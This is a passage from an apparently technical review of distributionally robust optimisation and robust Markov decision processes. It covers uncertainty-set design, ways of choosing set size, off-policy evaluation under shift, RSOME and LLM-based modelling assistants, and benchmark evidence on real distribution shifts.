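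A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, lets the adversary choose separately for each state but can link the actions within a state. Suppose exactly one of two treatments works, but nobody knows which. An (s, a)-rectangular set lets both fail at once, so the worst-case chance of recovery is zero. An s-rectangular set can require that exactly one works, and choosing by coin toss then guarantees a 50% chance. The best policy may therefore have to choose at random, which Grand-Clément notes is hard to explain to practitioners.

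This restriction is hard to relax much further. Grand-Clément proves that a convex set must be s-rectangular if the Bellman equation gives the right answer for it under every choice of rewards, starting point and discount factor.

### How pessimism compounds

If a machine has a 1% chance of failing at each step, it survives ten steps with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. An L1 ball of radius 0.2 lets the adversary move 0.1 of probability from survival to failure, which raises the failure chance to 11%. If the adversary can do this at every step, the chance of surviving all ten falls to about 31%. If an expert who knows the machine judges that new conditions could add at most one percentage point to the failure chance at each step, the chance of surviving all ten is at least about 82%.

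| Failure chance per step | Survival over 10 steps | Survival over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (nominal) | 90% | 61% |
| 2% (expert's cap) | 82% | 36% |
| 11% (L1 radius of 0.2) | 31% | 0.3% |
| 11% at one step, 1% at the rest | 81% | 54% |
| 11% at two steps, 1% at the rest | 73% | 49% |

An expert's mistakes compound as well. If the failure chance is really 5%, survival over ten steps is 60%, well below the promised 82%.

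The last two rows use a different kind of knowledge, that bad conditions are rare. In the "lightning does not strike twice" model, the adversary may depart from the nominal probabilities at most k times in each sequence. The user adds the number of departures so far to the state so that the Bellman equation applies again. Grand-Clément points out that the decision maker must then be able to see when a departure has happened. This is a demanding requirement if they can see only which state came next.

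### Smaller sets from the same data

Many robust MDPs take their radius from a confidence bound on the transition probabilities. With S states, A actions and n records of a given state and action, a standard L1 radius for confidence 1 − δ is

$$\psi=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{S\,A\,2^{S}}{\delta}}$$

Suppose the machine has two states, working and failed, and failed in 10 of 1,000 recorded steps. At 95% confidence the radius is 0.10, so the chance of failure at each step can rise to 6% and the chance of surviving ten steps can fall to 54%. Because of the 2^S, a problem with 100 states needs about 15 times as many records for each state and action to get the same radius.

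*Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) replaces this formula with a Bayesian one. The user states a prior belief about the transition probabilities, updates it with the data, and draws samples from the updated belief. The radius is the smallest that leaves a probability of at most δ/(SA) outside the ball. With a flat prior (every failure rate equally likely beforehand), the machine's failure chance can rise only to about 1.8%, and its chance of surviving ten steps is at least 83%. The results differ because the first formula ignores that estimates of rare events vary less. An expert can also use a more informative prior, such as one based on similar machines, but the guarantee then depends on that prior.

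Petrik and Russell argue that even this set is larger than necessary. A confidence region protects every possible policy at once, when the user needs protection only for the policy they will use. Their algorithm, RSVF, works as follows:

1. Start with a guess at the value of each state.
2. For each state and action, use the posterior samples to find a low estimate of the expected value of the next state, one that the true figure exceeds with high probability.
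3. Choose a small L1 ball, adjusting its centre as well as its radius, that contains at least one distribution with an expected value no higher than this estimate.
4. Solve the robust MDP. If the new state values aren't yet protected, add them to the list of guesses and repeat.

The final ball needn't contain the true transition probabilities. It only has to contain something at least as bad for the chosen policy.

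Weighted norms change the shape of the ball instead. The limit becomes Σ wᵢ|pᵢ − p̄ᵢ| ≤ ψ, where p̄ is the nominal distribution and wᵢ sets how much a change in the probability of next state i counts towards the limit. *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2019) and *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) choose the weights that give the highest guaranteed value. The adversary gains most by moving probability between states with very different values, so those changes should have the largest weights. The user must recalculate the radius ψ for the new weights, or the set could exclude disastrous distributions that are consistent with the data.

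All these methods allow for sampling error, not for a real shift such as moving the machine to a colder climate.

### Linking the states

Rectangular sets can also be too large because they don't account for what states have in common. Suppose a drone flies five steps out and five steps back. A wind that raises the failure chance at each step by up to one percentage point on the way out lowers it by the same amount on the way back. In a rectangular set, the wind can be against the drone in both directions, and survival can fall to 82%. If the wind has to be the same throughout, survival is at least 90.4%, almost exactly the nominal value.

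Goyal and Grand-Clément proposed linking states through shared factors in *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018). Each transition distribution is a known mixture of a few factor distributions:

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_{sa}(i)\,w_i(s')$$

The adversary chooses each factor wᵢ from its own set, and the choice affects every state that uses that factor. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) extends this to problems where only some states share factors.

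Grand-Clément shows that linking states through shared factors doesn't change any policy's worst case if rewards don't depend on the next state. The worst case is the same as in the rectangular set that offers each state and action the same options separately. This is because the worst version of a factor is the one that leads to the least valuable next states, and that version is the same for every state. Models of this kind therefore can't represent the drone's wind, which helps in some states and hurts in others. Shared factors can still narrow the options for each transition, since data from many states inform the same few factors. If rewards do depend on the next state, the equivalence no longer holds, and finding the worst case is NP-hard even with a single factor.

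Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, allow more general links. In their example, a Mars rover receives commands through two unreliable satellite channels. The chance that a command gets through is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂. The weights v₁ and v₂ are known and depend on the rover's position, while the channel reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂ are unknown. The method computes a confidence interval for each transition probability, then keeps only the values of θ that place every probability within its interval.

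Suppose data from two positions show that θ₁ is between 0.8 and 0.9 and θ₂ is between 0.6 and 0.8. At a third position that uses both channels equally, the chance must be between 0.7 and 0.85, even if the rover has never been there. An ordinary interval method would allow any value from 0 to 1.

The resulting set isn't rectangular, so Schnitzer and colleagues enclose it in slightly larger rectangular sets, for which they can solve the problem. These sets keep the guarantee and the narrower intervals but let θ differ between positions. For the drone, any such enclosure would lower the bound back to 82%. The researchers report substantially tighter estimates than interval methods give on a range of benchmarks.

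Other recent work avoids rectangular sets. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) studies the long-run average reward under sets such as joint confidence regions, which limit all the transition probabilities together.

In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) maximise average reward over the shifts considered possible, instead of worst-case reward. They represent each shift as a change to named mechanisms in a causal graph, such as the friction under a delivery rover's wheels. The rover keeps a probability for each combination of state and shift, and updates it after every observation. They prove that for a fixed number of steps, the best achievable value is still the maximum of a set of linear functions of these probabilities, the property that standard planning algorithms rely on. A rover that can work out what has changed needn't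 prepare for every possibility at every step, but it has no guarantee for the worst shift. The paper contains no experiments.

### Judging a new policy from old data

A hospital may want to know how a new treatment policy would perform before using it. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from records of patients treated under the old policy. If the old policy gave a drug to half of the older patients and the new one gives it to all of them, each older patient who received the drug counts twice and the older patients who didn't receive it don't count. The weight W is the new policy's probability of giving the treatment the patient received, divided by the old policy's probability of giving it.

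This assumes that future patients resemble past ones. Singh and colleagues relax that assumption with RISe, their set of bounded changes to variables that an expert has marked on a causal graph. They begin with contextual bandits, problems with one decision per patient. Z is the marked context, such as age, T is the treatment and Y is the outcome. The distribution of Z may shift, while the new policy and the outcome's dependence on Z and T stay fixed. If no context can become more than 1/β times as common, the worst-case average outcome is

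$$\sup_{\eta}\left\{\eta-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\big(\eta-\mathbb{E}_P[W\,Y\mid Z]\big)_+\Big]\right\}$$

This is the average over the share β of contexts with the worst expected outcomes. (The paper prints the mirror-image formula, which suits losses.)

Suppose half of the patients are over 65, and under the new policy 60% of them would recover, compared with 90% of the younger ones. The ordinary estimate of the recovery rate is 75%. With β = 0.625, the share of older patients can rise to 80%, which gives a worst case of 66%. If an adversary could also select patients by whether they recover, the worst case would be 60%.

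For a Markov decision process, the method splits the state into a marked part and the rest. Only the marked part's transition probabilities may change, and the rest still depends on the marked part in the usual way. The uncertainty set is still (s, a)-rectangular, so the robust Bellman equation applies.

### The bandit experiments

Singh and colleagues first used 2,000 simulated records in which one of two context variables shifts, with β = 0.8. They compared each method's estimate with the new policy's true value. For small shifts, the ordinary estimate, which did not account for the shift, was the most accurate. RISe was best for moderate shifts, and a joint ball was best for large shifts, which need a larger uncertainty set.

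They then evaluated a policy for dosing warfarin, using a dataset of 5,528 patients. The policy chose the right dose less often for patients whose race was not recorded, and the researchers increased the share of these patients in the test data. RISe had a lower squared error than the joint ball (around 0.7) or an estimate that corrected only for the change of policy (around 0.1). Squared error favours worst-case estimates that are close to the truth, even if they are slightly too optimistic. A hospital that wants a guarantee needs to know how often the true value falls below the estimate, which squared error doesn't measure.

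### The sequential experiments

In one sequential test, a walker moves on a six-by-six grid with a cliff along one edge and sometimes slips towards the cliff. The walker loses 1 point for each step and 100 for falling. The state also includes a random number unrelated to the walker's movement. RISe lets only the position's transitions change, while the joint set also lets the random number's distribution change. The other test is a simulator of sepsis treatment with 1,440 states, in which discharge earns 1 point and death loses 1. In this test, RISe lets only the way patients' glucose levels behave change.

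| Test | Ordinary value | Joint worst case | RISe worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff, β = 0.8 | −1,136 | −1,222 | −1,191 |
| Cliff, β = 0.4 | −1,136 | −1,448 | −1,416 |
| Sepsis, β = 0.8 | −0.037 | −0.939 | −0.662 |

On the cliff, RISe reduces the drop in value by 37% when β is 0.8 but by only 10% when β is 0.4. In the sepsis test, the joint worst case is close to certain death for every patient. RISe's worst case is about a third less pessimistic but would still make almost any policy look unsafe.

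Compounding helps to explain this. With a β of 0.8, no single transition can become more than 1.25 times as likely, but over ten steps a particular sequence of events can become 1.25¹⁰, or about 9.3, times as likely. Rectangularity adds to the problem because it lets glucose follow a different worst-case pattern in every state and under every treatment. An expert who marks glucose as the only variable that can change probably has in mind one new pattern for each type of patient.

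Neither sequential test compares the worst-case estimate with the policy's actual value in a changed environment. The tests show that marking variables makes the estimate less pessimistic, but not that it remains a safe lower bound.

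## How are the form and size of the set chosen in practice?

Most DRO papers take the type of set as given. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that the literature offers little help in choosing between types, such as KL and Wasserstein balls. A user can combine the methods for restricted sets into a procedure:

1. List the variables that affect the loss, including any that nobody records, such as income.
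2. Mark the mechanisms that may differ in the new setting, and write down why the others should stay the same.
3. Choose a type of set that can express what the experts know.
4. Set its size.
5. Find the worst-case distribution and describe it to the experts in their own terms, such as the share of sick patients who get a test.
6. If the experts say it couldn't happen, add the fact that rules it out. Then ask them for plausible changes that the set leaves out, enlarge it if necessary, and repeat from step 5.

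The second half of step 6 is easy to forget. Looking at the worst case can reveal absurd shifts in the set, but not realistic ones that are missing.

For step 3, the main options are:

| What the user knows | Type of set |
|---|---|
| Only the size of the smallest group to protect | Density ratio cap |
| Which inputs may change | Marginal DRO |
| Which mechanism may change, but not how | Conditional set with a proportion β |
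| The direction of the change | Shift function |
| Which groups may become more common | Mixtures of groups |
| Averages, ranges or the shape of a distribution | Moment set |
| Measurements may drift | Wasserstein ball |

### Covering the true distribution

A common way to set the size is to make the set just large enough to contain, with 95% confidence, the distribution that produced the data. For a total variation ball, half of the L1 radius used in robust MDPs is enough. With S possible outcomes and n records, this is

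$$r=\frac12\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\log\frac{2^{S}}{0.05}}$$

The table applies this to the four patient groups, assuming their shares in the sample match those at the home hospital. The hospital that tests only half of its sick patients is at a distance of 0.115, and the diagnostic model's loss there is 0.4175.

| Records | Radius | Worst-case loss | Does the set contain the hospital that tests less? |
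|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.170 | 0.484 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 0.054 | 0.391 | No |
| 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.362 | No |

With 100 records, the set contains the other hospital's distribution only by accident. With more data from the home hospital, the set no longer contains that distribution, and the bound fails at the other hospital. The 95% confidence level applies to repeated samples from the home hospital, not to other hospitals or later years.

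Even for sampling error, a ball is larger than necessary, because it limits deviations that wouldn't raise the loss. Schuurmans and Patrinos (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization using Cost-Aware Ambiguity Sets*, limit only the average loss of one candidate decision. If the user fixes the candidate before seeing the sample, a simple version of the limit is the sample average plus

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/0.05)}{2n}}\times(\text{highest loss}-\text{lowest loss})$$

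For the diagnostic model and 1,000 records, this gives 0.379 instead of 0.391. With only one finished model to evaluate, the method amounts to an ordinary confidence limit on its average loss.

Fang and colleagues use a set that does something similar for all the available decisions at once. The radius needed for coverage shrinks roughly as N^(−1/2), regardless of the number of variables.

Gotoh and colleagues object that users pick confidence levels such as 95% without considering the data or the decision. There is no reason to expect a level chosen this way to give the best results on new data.

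### Using held-out data

Another approach is to try several radii and keep the one whose solution does best on data not used for training. If the held-out patients come from the home hospital, this favours little or no protection. The original diagnostic model does better than its rival there, so the chosen radius will always be small enough for DRO to select the original.

Holding out a whole hospital or a later year is a better test of the radius, because the validation data then contain a real shift. But a radius that minimises average loss on one held-out hospital may still be too small for another.

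### Using differences between sites or years

If records exist from several hospitals, the user can measure how far each one is from the home hospital in the same units as the set. For a shift function, this would be the change in the log-odds of testing. For example, Subbaswamy and colleagues' second hospital tested 23% of patients instead of 11%.

Suppose the user sets the limit at the largest shift among k other hospitals. If the new hospital is like a random draw from the same population, the chance that its shift exceeds the limit is 1/(k + 1). This is 10% with nine hospitals and 5% with nineteen. Adding more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't lower the chance. If the set limits several rates separately, the new hospital is more likely to exceed at least one limit.

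Sampling error also makes small hospitals look more different than they are. In a sample of 50 sick patients, a 73% testing rate has a standard error of about six percentage points. A user who ignores this error will make the set too large.

### Plotting the worst case against size

Sometimes the user doesn't need to choose a size. They can plot each model's worst-case loss against the radius and see where the preferred model changes. The rival's loss is always 0.4, so DRO switches to it when the original model's worst-case loss exceeds 0.4. The table gives the switching point for total variation balls.

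| What may change | Increase in loss per 0.01 of radius | Radius at which DRO switches | Worst hospital at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 0.0080 | 0.064 | 56% of patients are sick; clinicians test 65% of the sick and 31% of the healthy |
| Testing rates only | 0.0060 | 0.086 | Clinicians test 56% of the sick |
| Disease rate only | 0.0023 | 0.227 | 73% of patients are sick |

If only testing rates can change, the radius is the share of all patients whose test status changes. The original model is therefore the safer choice unless a new policy could change the test status of more than 8.6% of patients. Clinicians can discuss whether a policy could do that without knowing what total variation is.

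### Worst-case sensitivity

The slope of such a curve at a radius of zero is what Gotoh and colleagues call worst-case sensitivity. If V(ε) is the worst-case loss in a set of size ε, it is

$$\mathcal{S}=\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{V(\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]}{g(\varepsilon)}$$

where g(ε) is √ε for smooth divergences such as KL and chi-squared, and ε for the other sets they study. For small sets, DRO therefore comes close to minimising the average loss plus g(ε) times the sensitivity. The type of set determines which feature of the losses the sensitivity measures.

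| Set | Worst-case sensitivity | Diagnostic model |
|---|---|---|
| L1 ball | Half the gap between the highest and lowest loss | 0.40 |
| Chi-squared ball | Standard deviation of the loss | 0.27 |
| Density ratio cap of 1 + ε | Average loss minus the lowest loss | 0.25 |
| Share ε of patients redrawn from the worst half | Average loss of the worst half minus the overall average | 0.19 |
| Wasserstein ball (W₁) | Steepest rise in loss per unit of distance moved | Depends on the user's distance |

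The units differ between rows, so the numbers can be used to compare models only within a row. The rival model's sensitivity is zero for the first four sets because its loss never varies.

Under a small density ratio cap, the adversary removes the best outcomes and spreads their weight evenly over the rest. The sensitivity of the worst-case expectation to the cap therefore depends on how good the best outcomes are, not on how bad the worst ones are.

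This can give bad advice, as an inventory example shows. A shop buys units for 2 and sells them for 10. It loses 4 for every customer it turns away, and unsold stock is worthless. Most of the 100 simulated demand values are low, but a few are very high, so the main danger is running out during a surge. Ordinary optimisation gives an order of 24 units. A chi-squared ball (ε = 1.7) raises the order to 44, while a density ratio cap (ε = 0.45) lowers it to 18. The smaller order reduces profit on the best days, which brings the average closer to the best outcome, but it leaves the shop more exposed to surges.

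A W₁ ball doesn't help here either. For any order between the lowest and highest recorded demand, moving demand by one unit costs the shop at most 10. Because this sensitivity is the same for all these orders, DRO gives the same order as ordinary optimisation over a large range of radii. Gotoh and colleagues recommend first looking at the losses under the ordinary decision, then choosing a set whose sensitivity depends on the part of those losses that causes concern.

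To choose the size, they plot average cost against sensitivity as ε increases. For the shop, a chi-squared set with ε = 0.114 reduces the sensitivity from 211 to 190 but also cuts average profit from 13.2 to 10.3. They say no point on this curve is correct for everyone. When the trade-off is this poor, changing the business may be better than changing the set. For example, the shop could pay its supplier for the right to return unsold units at 0.75 each. With an order of 44, this lowers the sensitivity from 186 to 178 without reducing average profit, if the supplier charges only the average cost of the returns.

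Sensitivity describes only small shifts. For the diagnostic model and a density ratio cap with β = 0.5, extending the initial slope gives a worst-case loss of 0.597, but the true value is 0.543. Sensitivity also doesn't measure whether a shift is plausible, but a user can still apply it to restricted sets, as in the second column of the previous table. That column shows that the diagnostic model is far more sensitive to testing rates than to disease rates, so experts should spend more time on the limits for testing rates.

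### Reshaping the set instead of enlarging it

A forecast can be wrong in a consistent way, for example by making long power cuts look too rare. A Wasserstein ball around it must be large enough to reach the truth, and it then also contains many distributions that are wrong in other ways. Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, reshape the ball using the forecast's past errors:

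1. Take outcomes that played no part in fitting the forecast, and find each one's percentile in the forecast made for it.
2. Estimate how these percentiles are distributed in each kind of situation. If the forecast is right, a tenth of them fall in each tenth of the scale.
3. Build a map T that moves each outcome to its corrected value.
4. Apply the map to every distribution in the ball.

With F for the forecast's cumulative distribution and G for the distribution of the percentiles, the map is

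$$T(y)=F^{-1}\big(G^{-1}(F(y))\big)$$

Suppose 10% of power cuts last more than ten hours under the forecast, but 20% actually do. Ten hours is then the 90th percentile of the forecast and the 80th percentile of the true distribution. If the forecast's 80th percentile is seven hours, the map moves seven hours to ten.

The map corrects the centre of the ball and changes the transport cost. Where the map stretches the forecast, the adversary can move outcomes further within the same budget. The set therefore widens where the forecast was too narrow and shrinks where it was too wide.

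The radius must cover the error in estimating G and the error from representing the forecast by m random scenarios. For outcomes between 0 and 48 hours, 90% confidence and 1,000 scenarios, the scenario error adds about 2.1 hours to the radius, and more scenarios reduce it. With enough calibration data, the whole radius goes to zero. Refitting the forecast doesn't bring the radius to zero if the type of model can't represent the true distribution, because the radius must always be at least as large as the remaining error.

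In four simulations, the method generally improved as calibration data increased. Refitting eventually did about as well as the method when the only problem was a shift in the mean, but it did worse when the forecasting model couldn't represent changing variance, heavy tails or a rare group of extreme outcomes.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the method on power-cut records from Indianapolis. They fitted a forecast to data from 2014 to 2016, then made a decision every month from January 2017. They set each method's radius from the preceding 12 months, aiming for 90% coverage, and measured losses relative to what someone who knew the outcomes could have achieved. Over most of the period, the reshaped set led to lower and steadier losses than an ordinary ball, with or without refitting. But correcting the forecast without reshaping the ball, or without any ball at all, did nearly as well at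 times, so much of the improvement may come from the better forecast.

The guarantee covers only outcomes that are a single number, and it assumes that the calibration records are independent draws from the distribution that matters for the decision. The method can correct an error only after it has appeared in the data, so a planned change in testing policy would not reshape the set until patients had experienced it.

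### Software for writing sets

A solver can't search through infinitely many distributions, so someone has to convert the DRO problem into a finite one, usually through its dual. Chen and Xiong (2024) point out in *RSOME in Python* that doing this by hand is tedious and leads to errors. Their free package, RSOME, lets users write the set in notation close to the mathematics, then converts the problem and sends it to a solver.

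The user divides the possibilities into scenarios and states up to three kinds of fact:

- the range of outcomes in each scenario
- limits on averages within a scenario or group of scenarios
- limits on the scenarios' probabilities

For example, the four groups of patients could be four scenarios, with a constraint that keeps the total probability of the two sick groups at 50%.

In Chen and Xiong's main example, a taxi operator sends cars to different districts before knowing demand. A decision tree uses rainfall records to sort past data into at most four scenarios, and the data in each scenario give the mean, variance and range of demand. Each scenario's probability is fixed at its past frequency. An operator who expects a wetter year would need to let those probabilities change too, which the package allows.

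The RSOME user guide describes a command that lists which ranges and averages the user has specified for each scenario. Users can check this list for missing ranges, but it doesn't show whether the ranges they specified are correct.

### Language-model assistants

Users still have to write the model in RSOME's notation, and several research groups have tried to automate this step with language models. Bertsimas and Margaritis (2025) ran an early test in *Robust and Adaptive Optimization under a Large Language Model Lens*, giving ChatGPT 3.5 the rules for converting classical robust problems. ChatGPT made few or no errors on simple problems but some on harder ones. *DAOpt* (2025) starts from a description and data, identifies the uncertain quantities and writes RSOME code. *Crossroads of Optimization under Uncertainty* (She, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates six types of uncertainty model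 to study which type suits which problem.

LLM4DRO also produces RSOME code. According to *RobustOPT* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), LLM4DRO first checks a structured version of the model against the user's description and prompts the user for any missing information. The paper's system, also called RobustOPT, derives the finite problem itself, so users can read and edit the equations before the system writes solver code.

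RobustOPT prompts users to specify what they want to protect against when the problem description doesn't make this clear. In one example, an investor splits money equally between two assets whose returns could fall short by up to 3 and 4 percentage points. If both shortfalls can reach their maximum at once, the portfolio's return can fall by up to 3.5 points. If the investor chooses a joint limit based on how the two shortfalls are related, it falls by at most 2.69 points.

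The choice of set can change the decision as well as the bound. In another example, a company divides 20 blocks of work among five sites whose costs depend on shared factors. With a joint limit on the factors, the best plan has a worst-case cost of 8,389 yuan. If every factor can reach its limit at once, that plan's worst-case cost rises to 10,336 yuan, and moving 7.77 blocks to other sites reduces it to 9,761 yuan.

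### Checking the conversion

A program can give the right answer even when it models the uncertainty incorrectly. In Jin and colleagues' example, a buyer divides an order between two suppliers. When one adds a surcharge of ξ, between 0 and 1, the other adds 1 − ξ, so the two surcharges can't both reach their maximum. A faulty conversion lets them do so, but the program still chooses the right supplier because the first charges 2 more per unit, which outweighs any difference in surcharges.

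| | Correct worst-case cost | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| Everything from the second supplier | 1 | 1 |
| Half from each supplier | 1.5 | 2 |
| Half from each, if the first supplier drops its extra charge | 0.5 | 1 |

Both versions recommend buying everything from the second supplier at a cost of 1, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal the error. Without the extra charge, the error matters because the faulty program gives every split the same cost and doesn't show that an even split is cheaper.

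RobustOPT's pointwise check tests for such errors by fixing a decision, such as an even split. A separate routine calculates that decision's worst-case cost directly from the original model and compares it with the cost the program gives. The system repeats this for many decisions, so it doesn't need to know the best one. One program written by a language model found the correct optimum, but its worst-case costs differed from the original model's at 54 of the 205 decisions tested.

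To measure how many errors the check finds, Jin and colleagues altered 256 models. In 211 cases the alteration changed the cost or feasibility of some decision and left a finite optimum. The check caught 181 of these when it tested many decisions, and 103 when it tested only the program's own answer. Comparing the optimum with a known correct value caught 136, but users don't normally have that value. The check was weakest on sets with curved boundaries, where it found 23 of 49 errors, although a search close to the boundary found at least 40.

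Of 93 runs in which the first check found a problem, only 26 passed the full evaluation after one or two automatic attempts to fix it.

The researchers also tested a library of conversion and coding rules that users can edit. With extended reasoning turned off, the language model wrote correct programs for 81 of 256 problems without the library and 241 with it. With reasoning turned on and no library, it got 255 right. The library therefore mainly saves time and money, reducing the average time from 340 seconds to 42 and the total cost from $9.38 to $2.90.

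All these problems were constructed for testing, and Jin and colleagues leave studies of how practitioners use the system to future work. The results therefore don't show whether the system helps people choose better sets.

The pointwise check compares the program only with the equations the user approved. In some test cases, those equations left out a requirement from the original description, such as a limit on the number of transport modes. The program left it out too, so the check found no disagreement.

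A badly chosen uncertainty set would also pass the check. If a user wrongly assumes that only the disease rate can change, a correct program gives the worst-case loss under that assumption, and the check confirms it. The diagnostic model may still do worse at a hospital that tests fewer sick patients.

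## Does restricting the set help on real shifts, and what if the expert is wrong?

Most experiments so far used artificial shifts, often of the kind the method was meant to handle. In tests on natural shifts, such as those between places, years or groups of people, DRO does not reliably beat ordinary training. But almost all of these tests use generic balls, so they are weak evidence about sets that experts have restricted.

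### The main study of tabular data

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares 22 methods on five datasets. Three come from the US census and cover income, changes of address and public health insurance. The other two cover traffic accidents and taxi rides. Most of the shifts are between places. For example, the researchers trained a model to predict income in California and tested it in Puerto Rico.

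To find out why accuracy fell, they used a method from Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. Write μ_P(X) for the model's average loss on people with inputs X in the original population P, and μ_Q(X) for the same average in the new population Q. The method constructs a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both populations. It then splits the rise in loss into three parts:

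$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]=\big(\mathbb{E}_S[\mu_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[\mu_P]\big)+\big(\mathbb{E}_S[\mu_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[\mu_P]\big)+\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[\mu_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[\mu_Q]\big)$$

The middle part comes from a change in the label given the inputs, and the other two come from a change in the inputs.

In the patient example, suppose the test order is the only input and the diagnostic model is moved to the hospital that tests half of its sick patients. The loss rises by 0.069, and the three parts are −0.004, 0.072 and 0.001. The method therefore attributes the whole rise to a change in the label given the input, although only the testing policy changed. It can identify which factor of P(X) P(Y | X) changed, but not which mechanism caused the change.

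Liu and colleagues examined 169 pairs of populations in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 80% of the pairs (another passage gives 87.2%), they attribute most of the fall to a change in Y given X. They suspect these changes come mainly from missing variables, such as local economic conditions that affect income. The share of pairs may be lower for milder shifts, which they left out.

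The table shows the seven shifts they studied most closely. The falls in accuracy are for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees.

| Shift | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to Y given X | Were the DRO methods competitive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | No |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | Yes |
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | Yes |
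| Health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | No |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | No |
| Health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | No |
| Income, younger to older people (artificial) | 11.2 | 0% | Yes |

There is no obvious link between the type of shift and whether DRO did well. DRO's results depended heavily on settings such as the radius, and improved notably when the researchers chose those settings using labelled data from the new population. Part of DRO's disadvantage may come from the underlying model, because the DRO methods trained neural networks while many rivals used XGBoost. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a later version of the study, reports that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The choice of model and the tuning mattered more than the uncertainty set or its radius.

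In the same study, a model trained on the largest demographic group in Adult or COMPAS did almost as well on the smallest group as the best model for that group. Older experiments on these datasets therefore hardly test what happens when the distribution of Y given X differs between demographic groups.

### Other benchmarks

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, tested 19 methods on 15 tasks, including predictions of sepsis, hospital readmission and loan repayment. None consistently beat ordinary baselines. Methods designed for shift, including DRO, could reduce the fall in accuracy between the original and new populations, but they were also less accurate on the original one. A smaller fall does not by itself make a model better, since a model that drops from 72% to 69% is less accurate on both populations than one that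 drops from 80% to 70%.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) used 7,650 pairs of US states in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*. They wrote each census record out as text, converted the text into numbers with a language model and trained a small neural network on those numbers. They compared this network with methods that used the original tables, including five kinds of DRO. Among pairs with a clear winner, the network performed best in 85% of the income pairs but only 45% of the health insurance pairs.

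Further training on 32 labelled people from the new state raised these figures to 86% and 56%. On the 500 hardest insurance pairs, it improved performance by 5.4 percentage points on average. So a few labels from the new state can help even when nobody has specified how that state differs.

In a talk also called *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Namkoong (2024) said that robust algorithms, including his own, had not contributed to any major success in AI, though he still found them useful for small adjustments such as improving fairness. He also co-wrote both census studies, so much of the negative evidence comes from one research group, but Gardner and colleagues' results are consistent with it.

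### How much of this tests restricted sets?

Very little of it does. The table lists the sets in each study.

| Study | Generic balls | Sets with some restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | CVaR and chi-squared, with and without a filter for outliers | Groups by sex, or by hour for traffic data |
| Gardner and colleagues | CVaR and chi-squared | Groups by source of data or by label |
| Zeng and colleagues | KL, chi-squared, CVaR, Wasserstein and a combined version | None |

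The groups came from existing columns in the data. Nobody asked an expert which mechanisms might differ between populations such as California and Puerto Rico. These studies also measure the trained models' accuracy, not whether a worst-case bound holds in the new population.

In *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, Namkoong reports two small tests of restricted sets. In the first, a model trained on people under 25 had to predict income for older people, and the adversary could change only the inputs that differed most between age groups. In the second, which used the Nebraska-to-Louisiana shift, the adversary could change the label and a subset of the inputs. Income was an obvious choice for that subset because its relation to insurance coverage had shifted the most.

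In both tests, performance varied a lot with the choice of variables. The researchers chose the variables by looking at real differences between the groups or states, which an expert would have to guess before deployment, so the tests don't show that experts choose well. For evaluation, the closest test of the limits an expert sets is the sepsis study, which compared one model's predicted worst case with its accuracy at one other hospital.

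### When the restriction is wrong

An evaluator who wrongly assumes that only the disease rate can change, by up to ten percentage points, would report a bound of 0.3712 on the diagnostic model's loss, but the loss is 0.4175 at the hospital that tests half of its sick patients. More data from the home hospital would narrow the confidence interval around 0.3712 and make the wrong bound look more certain.

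The best direct evidence of what happens when someone blames the wrong mechanism comes from October 2026. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, studied a model that predicts which users will leave a music streaming service. They wanted to estimate its current performance before anyone knew who had left. They simulated two changes that both make users look less active:

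- Users really listen less, which makes them more likely to leave.
- A faulty link between two tables records zero activity for a random half of users, whose real behaviour hasn't changed.

They compared two standard estimates. Importance weighting gives more weight to past users who resemble current ones, which assumes covariate shift. Optimal transport matches current users to past ones and assigns them the past users' labels, which assumes the records changed but the outcomes didn't. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1.

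| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well when its assumption is right, but when the assumption is wrong or only half right, its estimate is worse than reporting the old score. For example, importance weighting treats users with missing records as if they were inactive and therefore likely to leave. These methods give estimates for one new population, not worst-case bounds, but an uncertainty set that specifies the wrong mechanism would be based on the same mistake.

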